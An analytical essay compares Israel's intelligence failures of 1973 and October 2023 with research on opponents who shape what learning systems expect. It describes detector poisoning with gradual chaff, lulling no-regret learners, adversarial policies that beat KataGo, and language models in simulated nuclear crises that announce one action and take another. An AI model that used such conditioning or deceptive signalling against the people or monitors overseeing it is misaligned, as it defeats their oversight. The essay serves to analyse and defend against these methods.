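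Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the force Hamas hoped to build one day. Ynetnews reports that the Operations Directorate discussed it only twice in 2022. That November, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages devoted one page to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid". Halevi did not learn of the plan until after the 7 October attack, although he had commanded both AMAN and Southern Command. Some officers who read the 2022 version never heard about the 2018 version, so they did not know that Hamas had been working on the idea for years. That history suggests the plan was more than a passing ambition.

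A non-commissioned officer known publicly as V., who served in AMAN's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, reached the opposite conclusion from the same material. V. had followed Hamas's training and saw its fighters practising the plan. Shortly before the attack, V. emailed senior intelligence officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". Hanauer and Connell quote a lieutenant colonel's response to V.'s warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me."

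V. had recognised that an army gets better at what it rehearses, which many Israelis missed when they watched the Egyptians practise crossing the canal. Hamas's drills simulated the capture of Israeli villages and bases. They were good evidence against the claim that Hamas lacked the ability to attack, though they could not show whether it had decided to do so.

### The last night

At 21:00 on 6 October, dozens of SIM cards were activated in Gaza, some of them Israeli. According to Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*, the Shin Bet told AMAN, and intelligence officers discussed the activity until 23:30. Someone noted that similar activity occurred every few weeks. More signs followed during the night, and the officers found an explanation for nearly all of them.

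| Sign | Explanation on the night | What made it plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of SIM cards come on | Routine activity | The same thing had happened before without an attack |
| "Movements" within Hamas | Hamas feared that Israel would kill one of its leaders | Leaks from a cabinet meeting the week before suggested that Israel was considering it |
| Further unusual activity | Routine checks | Officers remembered similar incidents |
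| A local change in Hamas's rocket force | Too little to justify an alert | Hamas's elite force, the Nukhba, seemed to be keeping to its routine |

The border had been quiet that Friday, after a summer of weekly riots at the fence. In Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, a duty intelligence officer recalls having nothing to write in the daily report. Some commanders had brought their children to the base for the holiday.

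At 03:03 the Shin Bet told the other security bodies that several Hamas brigades were activating their phone networks, and that with other signs this "could point to Hamas offensive activity", according to Michigan Public (2025). The Shin Bet sent a small team south. AMAN's senior officers agreed that the information did not justify even the lowest level of alert. At 04:30 Halevi told Finkelman, by then head of Southern Command, that anything was possible. The two men left the 671 soldiers of the Gaza Division at holiday readiness, and 157 of them died that day.

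Finkelman had foreseen this mistake at the meeting in July 2022, when he concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised its attack as a drill or if Israel attributed Hamas's heightened readiness to fear of an Israeli strike. Zitun cites a report that Finkelman used both explanations at 03:00 on 7 October. AMAN had used the same two in 1973, the first for Egypt and the second for Syria.

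The decision is harder to defend than Israel's reluctance to mobilize in 1973. Calling up 200,000 reservists would have disrupted the whole country, whereas waking a few hundred soldiers would only have interrupted their holiday night. A precaution that disrupts so little makes sense even when an attack is very unlikely. The officers mainly worried that Hamas would notice the alert and realize that Israel could see its preparations. Zeira had kept the special means switched off for a similar reason. The army's inquiry concluded that the troops could have been better prepared without exposing any source.

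### Whether Hamas conditioned Israel

Ilnai (2024), in *The signs were there*, reports that the Shin Bet had seen the SIM cards activated several times before, including at Passover 2022, and that the agency and the army had taken it for a drill. The Shin Bet's inquiry found that its agents dismissed the 45 cards activated before the attack because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier.

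At least some of these occasions were probably more than drills. Zitun writes that Hamas first planned to invade during the Jewish holidays in the autumn of 2022 and then at Passover in 2023, but postponed the attack because the Nukhba needed more training. According to JNS's *IDF*, which relays a Channel 12 report, the army found that Hamas had sent its fighters the same sequence of emojis, telling them to switch to Israeli SIM cards, in September 2022, in April 2023 and before the attack itself. Ynetnews dates the near-attacks somewhat differently, to around Passover and Independence Day in both years.

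Analysts had therefore been recording cancelled attacks as harmless activity, as Israel had done when Sadat dropped his plan to open fire at the end of 1972. Suppose that the cards came on 26 times in the eighteen months before October 2023, and that Hamas had been about to attack on two of those occasions. An analyst who counted only the attacks that took place would find none in 26 cases, while one who knew what Hamas had intended would count two near-attacks, or one in thirteen. Israel learned of the near-attacks only during the war, so no analyst could have made the second count at the time. But when no attack followed, an analyst could have asked whether Hamas had planned one and called it off.

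None of these accounts shows that Hamas activated the SIM cards to get Israel used to seeing them activated. The Jerusalem Post reports that one purpose of the Israeli cards was to disrupt Israeli tracking, which suggests that Hamas hoped Israel would not notice them. An army can condition an observer only if it lets him watch, as Egypt did at the canal. The reassuring record of SIM activations looks like a by-product of Hamas preparing in earnest and then waiting.

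By contrast, Ynetnews reports that Hamas used the riots at the fence as cover for planting explosives along it. Israeli soldiers saw crowds there week after week, so people near the fence were no longer unusual. The army's inquiries also describe years of deliberate strategic deception, in which Hamas used ceasefire agreements to strengthen Israel's belief that Hamas was deterred. That is plausible, but Hamas may have kept the ceasefires because it needed time to train, which would have looked the same from outside. After failing so badly, the army also has some interest in describing Hamas as a master of deception.

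### Technology and the missing listeners

Israel relied heavily on technical collection in Gaza. Hanauer and Connell write that it trusted sensors and border technology too much, had too few human sources, and had closed the army's unit for open sources such as public statements and social media. A Shin Bet informant did warn of an attack in the week after Yom Kippur, but the agency ignored the report.

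The army's inquiry said that Israel had been "deaf and blind". Unit 8200 had focused for years on Hamas's senior leaders and, as a matter of policy, did not follow junior commanders. It had stopped monitoring field operatives well before the war. On the night before the attack, Hamas briefed dozens of men and then thousands, and one fighter later told interrogators that he had phoned his commander because he had forgotten his rocket launcher.

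In the summer of 2026 Roni Numa, a retired major general who heads the army's committee on Jericho Wall, criticised another kind of reliance on machines. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* reports that he was shocked to find that "very serious people" in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace human listeners. Numa wanted an Arabist who understood the culture as well as the language and could interpret what he heard. The software may transcribe every word correctly and still miss the speaker's tone, or the significance of a local expression that would have made an experienced listener suspicious.

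His reported remarks do not show how many listeners the army had replaced, or include an example of a conversation that the software got wrong. They also concern transcription, not the assessment of whether Hamas would attack. Ynet writes, less precisely, that intelligence had begun to use "the machine" to form conclusions, but it names no system. People made the documented judgments. Officers and politicians decided that Hamas was deterred, a lieutenant colonel dismissed V.'s warning as imaginary, and commanders discussed the signs by telephone on the last night. Technical sensors detected the SIM cards, but human analysts discounted them.

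Automation may still have done harm by leaving fewer people in AMAN who could have disagreed. Someone who has listened to the same Hamas commanders for years may sense that they mean what they say, and can argue with a superior about it. But better transcription would not have recovered the conversations Unit 8200 had stopped monitoring.

### Dissent in 1973 and in 2023

Uri Bar-Joseph, who blames Zeira for much of the failure of 1973, thinks the failure of 2023 was very different. He told Ynetnews that many people inside AMAN warned of the danger in 1973, but its director ignored them. In 2023 most of the directorate was wrong along with its director, which he calls "intolerable conformity".

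The army's inquiries go even further and claim that nobody detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". V.'s emails show this is untrue. Hanauer and Connell also credit many junior analysts and the young women who watched the border cameras with correct warnings, and blame their superiors for ignoring them. They wrote before the army published its inquiries and relied largely on the press, which had sought out people whose warnings had been ignored. Testimony to Numa's committee supports only two or three such cases, all non-commissioned officers in AMAN who insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan.

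Bar-Joseph's contrast between 1973 and 2023 holds if it is limited to senior analysts. In 1973 most of AMAN's senior analysts of Egypt and Syria had come to expect war, so a different director could have changed the estimate by asking them. In 2023 a new director who consulted his senior analysts would probably have heard that Hamas was deterred, and would have had to look much further down the ranks to find V.

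V. did reach senior officers, whereas Siman-Tov's papers of 1973 had stopped at Southern Command. Zusia Keniezer, whom Shalev called an alarmist in 1973, later said that having an officer able to say something different mattered less than whether the person running the discussion could listen to arguments against his own view.

### Whether the reforms failed

On 21 and 26 September 2023, the head of the devil's advocate unit wrote to senior decision-makers in the army and the government to warn of a possible Hamas attack, as the Israeli press revealed in January 2024. The letters changed nothing, and the unit's design may be partly to blame. Suppose the unit would warn before nine attacks in ten, but would also warn in half of all quiet periods. Its warning would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. Readers have good reason to discount disagreement from a colleague who they know is required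 to disagree. V. was not required to disagree, so V.'s warning deserved more weight.

Southern Command set up red teams only in the weeks before the attack, to challenge its assumptions about the protests at the fence and about Hamas in general. At the end of September they reported that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation, which matched the prevailing estimate. Their next report was due in November. A red team drawn from the same army, with the same information and the same idea of the enemy, can follow its instructions and still confirm the estimate.

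JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7* cites the army's finding that no level of intelligence made a structured assessment of the situation on the night before the attack. The inquiry thought that a single authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert. This complicates the case made by the reformers of 1974, who wanted to end AMAN's monopoly. Having several agencies can protect a government against one bad estimate, but only if somebody also puts all of their evidence together.

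Other critics think Israel's reforms addressed the wrong problem. Ynet argues that Israeli intelligence never analysed the roots of the 1973 failure in depth because it thought it better to rebuild than to revisit old mistakes, and Bar-Joseph calls the war's legacy largely ceremonial. Ynet most emphasises the decline in analysts' knowledge of Arabic and Arab culture, which it says both rounds of inquiries treated as a low priority. The record of 1973 partly supports this view, since most of AMAN's specialists on Egypt and Syria were right by the end. But their expertise was not enough, because the director overruled them.

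Shapira criticizes Israel for treating warning as a way to detect an invasion and seldom using it to question the army's own assumptions. As the danger from Arab armies receded, even warning of invasion lost importance. Officers came to expect wars to grow out of unintended escalation, which made a planned surprise attack seem outdated. Shapira calls October 2023 a fundamental surprise. Bar calls it a situational surprise "in the guise of" a fundamental one, because Israel knew Hamas well enough to recover quickly. The army had the plan in its files, so it can hardly claim that the attack was unimaginable, but it had misjudged how effective its deterrence was.

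Shapira also points out that intelligence officers could not say Hamas was no longer deterred without implying that Israel's policy towards Gaza had failed, which meant judging the work of the commanders and ministers they served. The reforms of the 1970s did little to address this difficulty, because more agencies and better methods do not remove the pressure on intelligence officers. Shapira wants commanders and intelligence officers to check their key assumptions together, but commanders who helped make a policy may not be its best critics.

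As of September 2026, the Israeli government had declined to establish a second Agranat Commission. Oren Solomon, a former head of one of the inquiry teams, complained in a radio interview reported by Srugim that Numa's committee had published no findings ten months after its appointment. On 4 October 2026 the army closed its own inquiries. JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate of appreciation and condemned the suppression of critical thinking. He also said that the army would grow and build its strategy around readiness for a surprise war, which would make it less dependent on warning.

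## Experiments in which an opponent shapes what a learning system expects

People made the judgements that failed in 1973 and 2023, but researchers have also tested whether an opponent can mislead a program in a similar way. Their experiments cover computer networks, abstract games, Go and simulated crises. Most of this work dates from 2009 to 2022, which is old for such a fast-moving field, though some of it has newer follow-up studies. The experiments with language models are recent.

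An opponent could not have conditioned the battle-planning programs of twenty years ago, because they did not learn. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes CADET, a program that turned a US Army commander's sketch of an operation into a plan of up to 500 detailed actions. The commander's staff could enter the enemy's likely moves, and fixed rules supplied the enemy's reactions. Nine officers graded plans without knowing who had made them. They gave CADET's plans an average of 4.2 out of 10 and those of human staffs 4.4, and they never thought that the program neglected the enemy. Yet CADET did not look ahead and had no way to deal with deception, so if an enemy had fooled the commander, it would have produced a detailed plan based on his mistake.

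A program that learns by watching the enemy can go wrong even if nobody has fooled the commander.

### Staged behaviour, false data and blind spots

Conditioning uses accurate data. The opponent stages the exercise that the program learns from, but the exercise really takes place and the sensors record it correctly, so checking the sensors would find nothing wrong.

With false data, the record itself is wrong, as when an intruder alters a sensor's readings or a planted agent sends an invented report. Better verification helps against false data. Security researchers often use "poisoning" for both false data and conditioning, which hides the difference.

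An opponent can exploit a fixed blind spot without first shaping what the program expects. The program already handles some unusual situation badly, so the opponent only has to find that situation and bring it about.

Israel faced something like all three in 1973. Egypt staged the canal exercises and kept stories about its army in the press after they had stopped being true, while AMAN's rule about strike aircraft already did not account for air-defence missiles.

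### Shifting a detector's idea of normal

Network operators use anomaly detectors to catch attacks that nobody has described in advance. The detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a set of measurements. The detector treats traffic that fits those patterns as normal and flags traffic when the part that doesn't fit is large.

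An attacker who plans to flood the network along a certain route can prepare by sending useless traffic, or chaff, along it while the detector is learning. Traffic on that route then varies more, so PCA treats the variation as one of the main patterns. When the flood arrives, most of it fits that pattern, and little is left over for the detector to flag.

In the group's tests, a small amount of chaff made the detector miss many more attacks. It missed 4 per cent at first. Chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4 per cent doubled that rate, and a 10 per cent increase raised it to 24 per cent. In a slower version, the "boiling frog" attack, the attacker adds a little more chaff each week, so that no week looks very different from the last. Weekly increases of 5 per cent over three weeks gave the attacker an even chance of evading detection. *Stealthy poisoning attacks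 on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that an attacker who prepares for moderately longer needs much less chaff.

Replacing PCA with a method less sensitive to extreme values protected the detector, but keeping more patterns did not. When both were trained on poisoned traffic, the new detector also raised fewer false alarms than the old one.

This attack, which the literature calls poisoning, was conditioning, since the attacker really sent the chaff and the detector measured it correctly. The closest military equivalent would be an exercise that grows a little every year until the real deployment is no bigger than the last rehearsal. Egypt's deployment of October 1973, however, was a record, so it would probably have set off a detector that measured only size.

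A simpler detector shows how much an attacker's progress depends on the detector's memory and on who supplies the data. Suppose it averages all past observations and raises an alarm when a new one lies further from that average than a set distance, the radius. An attacker who supplies every new observation can move the average towards his data by placing each one just inside the limit. If the average already rests on 1,000 observations, the first new one moves it by about a thousandth of the radius, and each later one moves it less because the average includes more observations. Moving it by one radius takes about 1,700 new observations, and moving it by five takes about 147,000. But if the detector gives each new observation a fixed weight of one thousandth, so that it slowly forgets the past, moving the average by five radii takes only 5,000.

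These figures assume that all the new data come from the attacker. If he supplies only a share *p*, honest observations keep pulling the average back, and it settles where the two forces balance:

largest shift = radius × p / (1 − p)

An attacker who controls 5 per cent of the data can shift the average by only about a twentieth of the radius, however long he keeps trying. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds for this type of detector and finds that an unconstrained attacker can poison it effectively, but that the right constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult.

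That is reassuring for a computer network, where most traffic comes from honest users. It is much less reassuring for an agency watching an army, because the opponent supplies almost every observation of his own behaviour, as Sadat's army did when it exercised at Suez.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examines the boiling frog attack in industrial plants, where neural-network detectors can keep training while in use. As the title suggests, the attack does not work equally well on every detector.

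### Lulling a program that learns from past costs

An anomaly detector only flags what is unusual, but a planner must also choose what to do, which it can learn from experience too.

Suppose a program decides every month whether to mobilize. Mobilizing adds 1 penalty point, whether or not an attack comes. Standing down adds no points in a quiet month and 20 in a month with an attack. Before each decision, the program adds up the points each choice would have received in all the months so far and picks the one with the lower total, standing down if they are equal. Its record begins with one past attack, so standing down starts at 20 points and mobilizing at 1.

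The opponent now holds harmless exercises for *n* months and then attacks every month.

| Harmless months | Total cost of standing down | Total cost of mobilizing | Choice when the first attack comes | Surprise attacks before the program mobilizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 11 | Mobilize | 0 |
| 19 | 20 | 20 | Stand down | 1 |
| 38 | 20 | 39 | Stand down | 2 |
| 95 | 20 | 96 | Stand down | 5 |
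| 190 | 20 | 191 | Stand down | 10 |

Every 19 quiet months let the opponent make one surprise attack, because they offset the attack's effect on the learning system's loss estimates. Each quiet month adds 1 to the apparent loss from mobilizing, and each attack adds 19 more to the loss from standing down than to the loss from mobilizing.

Over 190 harmless months and ten attacks, the program's losses total 219. Always mobilizing would have led to a loss of 200, and so would never mobilizing. The usual standard is regret, the difference between a program's loss and the loss from repeating the best single choice throughout. By that standard the program did fairly well, with a regret of 19 over 200 months. But a program that learned the same way until the first attack and mobilized every month after it would have lost only 48.

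Plain averaging is also predictable, so an opponent can time its attacks. If the opponent attacks every twentieth month, the program mobilizes for the 19 quiet months and stands down in the month of the attack. Its losses total 39, when either fixed choice would have lost 20. Standard algorithms choose partly at random, which makes their choices harder to predict. The good ones are "no-regret", meaning that their average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

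The opponent also gains less from lulling than the table suggests. If each surprise attack is worth 20 to him, ten of them are worth 200, or 1 a month over the 200 months. He could have had the same average by announcing that he would attack in one month out of twenty, chosen at random, because at that rate the program loses no more by standing down than by mobilizing. The Stackelberg value is the most he can get by announcing a strategy. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that no opponent can beat this value in the long run against a no-regret learner with only two choices. The same limit applies in games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

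War is not such a game, because Israel's mobilization costs would not have made Egypt richer. The limit also applies to averages over many rounds, and a country may not survive the first surprise attack long enough for its average to improve.

With a third choice, lulling can pay. Deng and colleagues give an example, shown here with the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| Opponent plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
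|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. Suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that always plays the move with the best total so far. In the first half that move is Left, and neither player gains or loses much. After the opponent switches, Left's total soon falls below zero. Middle is now the best reply and would earn the learner 1 point a round, but it would have lost 500 points in the first half, so its total stays negative until the end. Right's total is still zero, so the learner plays Right for almost all of the second half, and the opponent collects nearly 1,000 points.

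Middle is a little like mobilizing against an attack. It is the right choice once the opponent has changed, but it has a poor record from when the opponent was harmless.

The learner has almost no regret in the usual sense, because no single choice would have done noticeably better over the 1,000 rounds. It needs a stricter test that looks separately at the rounds in which it played Right. In those rounds, Middle would have done better. Algorithms that pass this stricter test are called "no-swap-regret", and Deng and colleagues prove that they limit any opponent to the Stackelberg value in the long run. A known method turns an ordinary no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

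An opponent who knows the game's payoffs can track the learner's totals and predict its next move without seeing its code. Deng and colleagues expressed the opponent's best plan as a problem of steering those totals, but left open how to solve it. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) examines how hard such planning is. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) also considers a learner that sets a limit on its own regret and, within that limit, acts against an opponent who is still exploring how it behaves. These are mathematical results about what is possible, so they do not show how often a real planner would meet such a game.

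### An attacker who never drops the act

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who keeps up a pretence throughout. In its security games, a defender rotates a few guards among many targets. The attacker watches to learn how often each target is guarded, then chooses where to strike. The defender does not know what the attacker values, so her program tries different guard schedules and infers his values from his choices.

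In one example, a single guard covers two targets, and losing either costs the defender 1. The attacker gains 3 by hitting target A when it is unguarded, but only 1 by hitting target B unguarded. If the program learns these values, it puts the guard at A three-quarters of the time. An attack on A then earns the attacker 0.75 on average and costs the defender 0.25. If the attacker instead behaves as if A were worth only 1 to him while the program is learning, the program divides the guard's time equally between the targets. He then attacks A, and the average gain and loss both double, to 1.5 for him and 0.5 for the defender.

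Gan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind the attacker always does best by making the defender learn her maximin strategy, which protects her against the worst possible enemy. She could have worked out that strategy without watching him.

Their defence is to stop applying the learned schedule mechanically. If the program learns that A and B are equally attractive, it can guard B slightly less than A. An attacker who really valued them equally would then choose B, so the impostor must do the same to avoid exposing himself. That earns him about half a point, less than the 0.75 he would have earned honestly. Gan and colleagues worked out the best policy of this kind for a finite list of possible attackers, and a rougher one for when the defender has no such list.

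They tested these policies on randomly generated games. In ordinary games, the defender lost very little by ignoring the manipulation. The loss was large only when the researchers ensured that the attacker could pose as a pure enemy, whose gains are exactly the defender's losses. In those games, the best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss.

The attacks are real and the defender records them correctly, so this is staged behaviour. But Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence. They note that he could sometimes gain more by dropping it, but exclude that option because it would alert the defender. Egypt dropped the pretence in October 1973. Alerting the defender matters much less to an attacker planning a single surprise than to one who means to attack repeatedly.

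### Blind spots in Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacking program could obtain the evaluation of any position from KataGo's neural network, but could not see the network's internal settings. KataGo did not change during the contest.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result.

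The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. The attacker lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With enough search to be much stronger than the best human players, it still lost 95.7 per cent. The attacker also won 72 per cent of its games against an unpatched KataGo searching ten million positions a move. Training KataGo on the attack did not remove the underlying weakness either.

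Even amateurs could beat the attacking programs at Go. Yet human experts learned the ring trick and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

Only the attacker was learning in these games. KataGo carried over no expectations about its opponent from one game to the next, so it was not being conditioned and would have been as likely to lose the first game as the thousandth. A military opponent with a copy of an AI planner could look for such weaknesses in private, without staging any exercises.

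### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model advising on a crisis can form expectations by reading a record of earlier events, without any change to its weights. An opponent whose actions fill that record can therefore shape what the model expects.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its rival and forecast the rival's next action. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, so neither saw the other's announcement until the following turn. Payne scored the actions on a ladder that reached tactical nuclear use at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores. Their memory of old turns faded, except for occasions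 when a rival had escalated far beyond what it had announced.

Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level actions. It usually went further than it had announced in mid-level actions (70 per cent) and high-level ones (60 per cent). Its rivals had this pattern in their records but failed to adapt. Payne thinks that Claude was deliberately building trust, but the private reasoning he quotes is about a "catastrophic" military position and the danger of accepting losses. A model with no plan to build trust could have produced the same figures if it had no reason to go further than it announced when little was at stake.

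GPT-5.2 provided the clearest case of a good record misleading a rival. In a contest over resources, Claude noted that GPT-5.2's actions had matched its statements perfectly for five turns, with a major conventional operation each time. Claude forecast another one, but GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold, which broke its pattern but may not have contradicted what it had said it would do.

Payne gives more attention to a game in which GPT-5.2 had the opposite reputation. Over 18 turns against Gemini, it had often announced more than it did. On turn 18, for example, it announced an action at level 350 and took one at 80. Gemini cited these gaps and expected an all-out conventional effort next. On turn 19, the last, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear campaign at level 725 and chose exactly that. The simulation's accident rule, which occasionally raises an action by up to three steps, then turned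 it into all-out war. GPT-5.2's long run of unfulfilled threats before that turn is closer to Egypt's record before 1973 than a history of kept promises would be.

Another game is weaker evidence than it first appears. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" behaviour "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but forecast only a nuclear threat, and the game ended in all-out war. Payne concludes that Gemini saw the danger but could not work it into its forecast. But GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, and an accident again raised it to war. Gemini's forecast was therefore close to what GPT-5.2 had chosen.

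In a third game, which did not depend on an accident, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude expected a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike, a much greater escalation, and won.

Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned these reversals. It lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with a deadline, so it may have been cautious only until defeat was near. Its record was equally misleading to the rival either way.

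The sample is small, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Newer models have also replaced the three he tested. His games show that a record of restraint can mislead a language model, but they don't show how often it would.

### Whether the models changed their minds

The models in Payne's games forecast their rivals' moves every turn, so the games also give some evidence on whether the models revised their beliefs. GPT-5.2's forecasts were on average 43 points too low on the ladder, and it kept predicting restraint as contrary evidence accumulated. Claude's forecasts were about 6 points too high, and Gemini's were 55 points too high.

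GPT-5.2 accepted at least some of the contrary evidence but explained it away. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude misjudged or could not control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued restraint and did not consider that a rival might exceed its signals on purpose. AMAN's officers similarly explained away Syria's tanks by attributing them to fear.

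An average error does not measure how much a model learned from any one event. A model might be wrong because it missed the contrary evidence, or because it noticed the evidence and gave it too little weight. To tell these apart, an experimenter could give the same model two histories that differ in one event, ask for the probability of an attack after each, and compare the change with what Bayes' rule requires. The experimenter could also vary the number of harmless turns before that event. If the same warning changed the model's estimate less after 40 harmless turns than after four, and Bayes' rule did not account for the full difference, the harmless turns would have had an effect beyond their value as evidence.

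### How close the experiments come to 1973

The experiments reproduce different parts of what happened to Israel in 1973.

| Study | Were the observations true? | Did the program learn from them? | Did the opponent then change course? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, by flooding the network | Conditioning |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, halfway through | Conditioning, proved rather than measured |
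| Gan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Staged behaviour without a reversal |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Fixed blind spot |
| Payne | Actions yes, announcements not always | Yes, from the record of past turns | In some games | Mostly conditioning, with some false statements |

Conditioning has therefore worked on machines, and Rubinstein and colleagues measured it most clearly. But their detector only had to recognise unusual traffic. It could not infer why someone was sending so much useless data along one route, which might have exposed the attacker. The simple averaging programs could not infer a sender's motives either.

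The language models wrote at length about what their rivals believed and wanted, which makes them the closest parallel to AMAN's analysts. But thinking about the opponent's motives did not reliably prevent misjudgments. Claude considered that desperation might push GPT-5.2 past its earlier restraint, yet still forecast a much smaller step than GPT-5.2 took.

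## What the 1973 case implies for AI military planners

No public source describes an armed force that lets a program decide whether war is coming. The systems in use mostly combine data, find targets and draft plans, and people still make the kind of forecast that AMAN got wrong in 1973. But some newer systems do parts of an intelligence officer's job, and a rival might be able to mislead them.

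### What armed forces delegate

Palantir develops the Maven Smart System, one of the Pentagon's flagship AI systems. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps, and speeds up the choice of targets. A Pentagon official told a conference in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people used it, twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). During the 2026 war against Iran, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

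Finding a missile launcher is a different task from judging whether its owner is about to use it. If Maven is wrong about a launcher, someone may find out within hours. AMAN was wrong about Sadat's strategy for most of a year, until the war exposed the error.

Staff also use Maven to condense material they would once have read. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, specialists built about 33 small applications in the first two weeks of the Iran war. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* describes one that summarises State Department cables and another that reviews the past day's movements in about 15 seconds. The claims come from one official, who spoke to Vincent (2026) for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Summarising means choosing what the commander will not see. A program built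 on AMAN's assumptions might have left out the message that explained the Soviet evacuation.

Thunderforge, a planning system, is closer to AMAN's work. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025, and the Indo-Pacific and European commands were to be the first users, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Defense One (2025) lists its purposes as campaign development, allocating resources across a theatre, and "strategic assessment". According to the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, its AI agents simulate war games and refine proposed courses of action. To do that, they need some model of what the opponent would do, so an assumption like the Concept could enter a plan without anyone having stated it.

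In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) of Scale AI propose using agents to run thousands of simulations overnight and watch for threats. If a weak sensor detected something unusual, the system would direct a better one at it. They also want to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which usually means supervising a process instead of approving each step.

There is little evidence that this improves planning. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a report that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster in independent tests, with no loss of quality, but it does not name the testers and it promotes a Scale AI guide for commanders. Even if accurate, the figure measures only the teams' speed, not whether they were right about the enemy.

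The Pentagon's chief AI officer told Congress in May 2026 that Maven's engineers build tools that "amplify human judgment", and described a project with European Command that uses AI agents to improve decision-making (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports continuing concern about the power of such agents. A commander's final decision is a weaker protection if everything the commander knows came through the same system.

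Chinese plans are harder to check. Finkel (2020), in *AI Singularity and the Growing Risk of Surprise*, cites the analyst Elsa Kania, who wrote in 2017 that China's army might use AI to support command even at the strategic level. She thought the army might be more willing than the American military to remove people from the process. In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander". It took the supreme commander's place in simulated campaigns but had no authority over real forces.

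### The case that peacetime behaviour can train a machine

Pikner (2021), an American army officer, proposes using peacetime behaviour this way in *Leveraging Multi-Domain Military Deception to Expose the Enemy in 2035*. He expects rivals to build targeting systems that learn in peacetime what American units look like, and he wants the army to influence what they learn. Teams would record everything a unit gives off on exercises and deployments, from radio emissions to social media posts and contracts with local firms, and the army could then build decoys to match. The army would save some methods of concealment for a real crisis, because a rival who saw them in peacetime would learn to look for other signs. Holding methods back contradicts the usual advice that armies should train as they fight. The Modern War Institute also recommends deception before a war, to keep the enemy from establishing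 an accurate baseline of normal activity.

Pikner wants the enemy to see units that are not there and fire at them, revealing the enemy's launchers and radars. Egypt's aim was almost the opposite, because it wanted Israel to see real divisions and do nothing. Both plans work because an observer has to learn about an army largely from what that army lets him see.

An Australian proposal is closer to what happened in 1973. In *Operations in deception*, Simpson (2020) imagines an enemy "sensing grid", a set of programs that combines all available intelligence, predicts Australia's next move and recommends a response. If the grid treats a sudden rise in military transport flights as a sign of attack, Australia could keep its flights just below the level that triggers a warning. If the grid keeps learning from live data, Australia could establish false routines until abnormal activity looked normal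 to it. Simpson takes this idea from slow attacks on computer networks, which resemble the ones Rubinstein and colleagues tested.

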